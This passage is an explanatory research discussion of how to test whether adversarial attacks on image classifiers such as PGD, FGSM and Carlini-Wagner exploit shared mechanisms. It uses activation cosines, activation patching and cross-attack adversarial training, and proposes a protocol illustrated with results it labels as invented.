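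But this comparison uses the whole activity, and in early layers most of that comes from the clean image. Suppose two attacks each change a layer's activity by a tenth of the clean activity's length, in directions at right angles to it and to each other. The cosine between the two attacked activities is still 0.99. If the changes are as long as the clean activity, the cosine drops to 0.5, even though the changes are still at right angles. Similarity can therefore fall with depth just because the effect of the attacks grows. Subtracting the clean activity first avoids this problem.

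Chen and colleagues also found that untargeted attacks were more alike in deep layers than attacks aimed at one common target class. They suggest that untargeted attacks mainly weaken the original features, while targeted attacks also add new ones. Failed attacks might explain part of the result. The untargeted attacks succeeded only 41% to 56% of the time, and images that keep their label probably produce activity closer to that of the clean images.

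The feature counts in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* show a similar divergence between FGSM and PGD. In the first of ResNet18's four groups of layers, both attacks activated about 1.3 times as many features as clean images. By the third group, the ratio was 1.03 for FGSM and 1.39 for PGD, and the gap was much larger in the fourth.

### Shared features or a shared label?

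In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) subtracted each network's activity on the clean image from its activity on the attacked image. They attacked photographs from eight ImageNet classes on five networks, using targeted versions of BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and also tested an adversarial patch. They then split the changes each attack caused in a deep layer into three main directions, which they call concepts, and computed the cosines between the concepts of different attacks.

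Some concepts from BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner pointed in similar directions, while those from the patch attack differed the most. Moving the network's activity on a clean image along one or two of these concept directions raised its confidence in the target class and lowered its confidence in the original one. This is better evidence than similarity alone because it shows that the directions can produce the mistake.

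However, the concepts may just represent the target class. When Mikriukov and colleagues attacked images of fruit, animals and vehicles with "taxi" as the target, they found large groups of similar concepts that included all these starting categories. An attack that produces the label "taxi" must eventually increase whatever activity leads the network to output that label. Attacks that create this activity in different ways would still look alike in a deep layer.

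A shared label can produce a sizeable cosine by itself. Suppose two attacks each change a layer's activity by a vector of length 1, and each vector has a component of 0.7 along the direction for "taxi". If the vectors are otherwise unrelated, their cosine is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49.

The method that Mikriukov and colleagues used to find concepts makes high cosines even more likely. It discards decreases in activity, so it mostly captures the activity an attack adds, which in a targeted attack is likely to be evidence for the target. It also produces vectors with no negative entries, so their cosine can't be below 0. Two unrelated vectors like this have a cosine of about 0.5 if their entries follow an exponential distribution. A researcher would therefore have to measure the baseline instead of assuming it is 0, for example by shuffling the entries of one vector.

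One way to control for the label is to compare the attacks with an ordinary photograph of the target class. Suppose two attacks make a network classify a fire truck as a taxi. If the changes they produce resemble each other no more than either resembles the change from the fire truck to a real taxi, their similarity probably reflects the label. Another way is to remove the component along the target-class direction from both attacks' changes and compare what remains. This works best in the last layer, where the network's weights give the class directions exactly.

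### Restoring activity one neuron at a time

Researchers can use activation patching to test which features caused the mistake, because similar activity alone doesn't show this. They run the network on the clean image and store its activity, then run it on the attacked image but replace the activity of one part with the stored values. If the correct label returns, or its score recovers, that part helped cause the mistake.

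Rathi and Yu, in *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, a student course paper, applied this to PGD attacks on the network GoogLeNet. They measured G, the logit of the original class minus the logit of the wrong class, and calculated

$$\text{patch effect} = \frac{G_{\text{patched}} - G_{\text{attacked}}}{G_{\text{clean}} - G_{\text{attacked}}}.$$

If G is 10 on the clean image, −10 on the attacked image and −6 after patching, the effect is 0.2, because patching moved G a fifth of the way back to its clean value. Rathi and Yu patched every neuron separately for each of 256 images, counting each convolutional filter as one neuron. For a typical image, the largest effect from any neuron was about 0.20 above the average.

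The best neuron varied from image to image, with 184 different best neurons across the 256 images. Rathi and Yu found 54 different best neurons when they attacked a single clean image towards 256 different labels, and 87 when they attacked 256 images towards a single label. The neurons an attack depends on therefore vary with both the image and the target, so a fair comparison of two attacks needs to hold both fixed.

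Nearly all the best neurons were in later layers, and Rathi and Yu conclude that PGD exploits those layers. But a neuron near the output affects the scores more directly, so patching it may help even if the harmful change began earlier. Their search for small groups of connected neurons had the same limitation. The groups, mostly of two or three neurons, had an average effect of 0.26, so much of the mistake must depend on activity elsewhere.

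The experiment covered only PGD, so it doesn't compare attacks. In a simple extension, a researcher could patch the same neurons after two PGD runs and a new attack, all with the same image and target, and correlate the three lists of patch effects. If the new attack depends on the same neurons as PGD, its patch effects should correlate with those of the first PGD run about as well as the second run's do.

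### Training against one attack and testing with another

Attacks can also share a mechanism in the behavioural sense, if the same defence stops both. The usual test trains a network on images from attack A and measures its accuracy under attack B. Raw accuracy is hard to interpret because some attacks are easier to resist than others, so it helps to compare the result with the protection that training on B itself would give:

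$$\text{shared protection} = \frac{\text{accuracy under B after training on A} - \text{accuracy under B without defence}}{\text{accuracy under B after training on B} - \text{accuracy under B without defence}}.$$

If an undefended network has 5% accuracy under B, and training on A raises it to 45% while training on B raises it to 55%, then training on A gives 80% of the benefit of training on B, which is a shared protection of 0.8.

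Stevinson and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, report that even as models grow, adversarial training mostly protects against the type of attack used in training. This doesn't prove that other types of attack use separate mechanisms, because little protection may carry over even between closely related attacks. For example, the networks that collapsed during FGSM training resist FGSM but not PGD.

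Two attacks can also have high shared protection without sharing a mechanism. If B makes smaller changes than A, a network that withstands A may withstand B just because B is weaker. Adversarial training also changes the whole network, so it could fix two unrelated weaknesses at once. One control is to train a third network on another attack of the same size that probably works differently. If the shared protection for that attack is 0.75, then 0.8 for attack A is little evidence that A and B share a mechanism.

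Training that protects a network may only make its weakness harder to exploit, without removing it. Stevinson and colleagues trained their arithmetic network with a method designed to guarantee its answers within a perturbation budget. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 85% at an L∞ budget of 0.005. PGD still succeeded with larger perturbations and used the same frequencies as before, so the weakness was still there.

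Running the test in both directions catches some of these problems. If training on A protects against B but training on B doesn't protect against A, the attacks may differ in strength, or A may exploit an additional weakness. Repeating the training at several perturbation budgets can help distinguish these explanations. The test is still less specific than patching because it doesn't identify the features involved.

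### A protocol for a new attack

If a new attack produces CIFAR-10 images far from PGD's, comparing it with two reference attacks makes it easier to judge whether it exploits a different weakness. A second PGD run shows how similar two runs of the same procedure look on this network. Nakkiran's constructed perturbations, which fool their source model but hardly any other network, show what to expect from an attack of the same size that probably uses different features.

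1. **Match the attacks.** Run all of them on the same network and images, with a budget of 8/255 and the same target class for each image. Report the L1 and L2 sizes of the perturbations, and keep only the images on which every attack succeeds.
2. **Compare directions with restarts.** Compute the cosine between the new attack and PGD on each image, and compare it with the cosine between the two PGD runs.
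3. **Compare activations.** Subtract the clean activity in several layers, remove the part along the target-class direction where possible, and compute the cosines again.
4. **Find the suspected features.** For each image, use patching to find the 20 neurons in a middle layer that contribute most to the first PGD run's success.
5. **Disable them.** Hold those neurons at their clean values while the network processes the images from the second PGD run, the new attack and Nakkiran's attack. Repeat with 20 other neurons whose activity the attacks changed by a similar amount.

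In step 2, if the cosine is well below the cosine between PGD runs, the new attack tends to make different pixel changes, but these could still affect the same features. If the cosine is not well below that level, the direction of the perturbations gives no reason to call the attack new.

If the new attack resembles PGD in step 3 as closely as a second PGD run does, the two attacks disturb the layer in similar ways, but it is still unclear whether those disturbances cause the mistake. If the new attack resembles PGD no more than Nakkiran's perturbations do, the two attacks probably use different features in that layer, although their effects could still converge in later layers.

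Step 5 gives the most direct answer. In these invented results, every attack starts with a success rate of 100%, because step 1 removed the failures. The table shows the share of images that still get the wrong label after the intervention.

| Second PGD run, suspected neurons disabled | New attack, suspected neurons disabled | Both attacks, other neurons disabled | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
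| 25% | 30% | 95% | Both attacks depend on the suspected features |
| 25% | 90% | 95% | PGD depends on them, but the new attack mostly doesn't |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | The search missed the important features, or each attack can do without them |
| 25% | 30% | 35% | Disabling almost any 20 neurons stops the attacks, so the test can't show a shared mechanism |

The number of neurons has to stay small, because restoring an entire layer that all later computation depends on would bring back the clean output after any attack, whatever its mechanism. If disabling PGD's neurons also stops Nakkiran's attack, the intervention is probably too broad to separate different weaknesses.

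A researcher could disable features from a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons, but would first have to measure what the autoencoder does by itself. In a large vision transformer that Stevinson and colleagues examined, replacing a late layer's activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction corrected the classification of 11% of the attacked images, but caused mistakes on 14% of the clean images that the network had classified correctly.

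The tests so far used finished perturbations. The last step is to rerun both attacks while holding the suspected neurons at their clean values, so that each attack can search for another way to succeed. If both fail even with many steps and restarts, both need to change those neurons to succeed within the budget. If both succeed, the network has other weaknesses, and the attacks relied on the same neurons only because they found that weakness first. If only the new attack succeeds, it can exploit a weakness that PGD can't reach or doesn't find.

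The experimenter should then repeat the procedure with neurons chosen from the new attack instead of PGD. Disabling PGD's neurons might stop both attacks, while disabling the new attack's neurons stops only the new one. That would mean the two attacks share some features but the new attack also needs others, so their mechanisms would overlap only partly.
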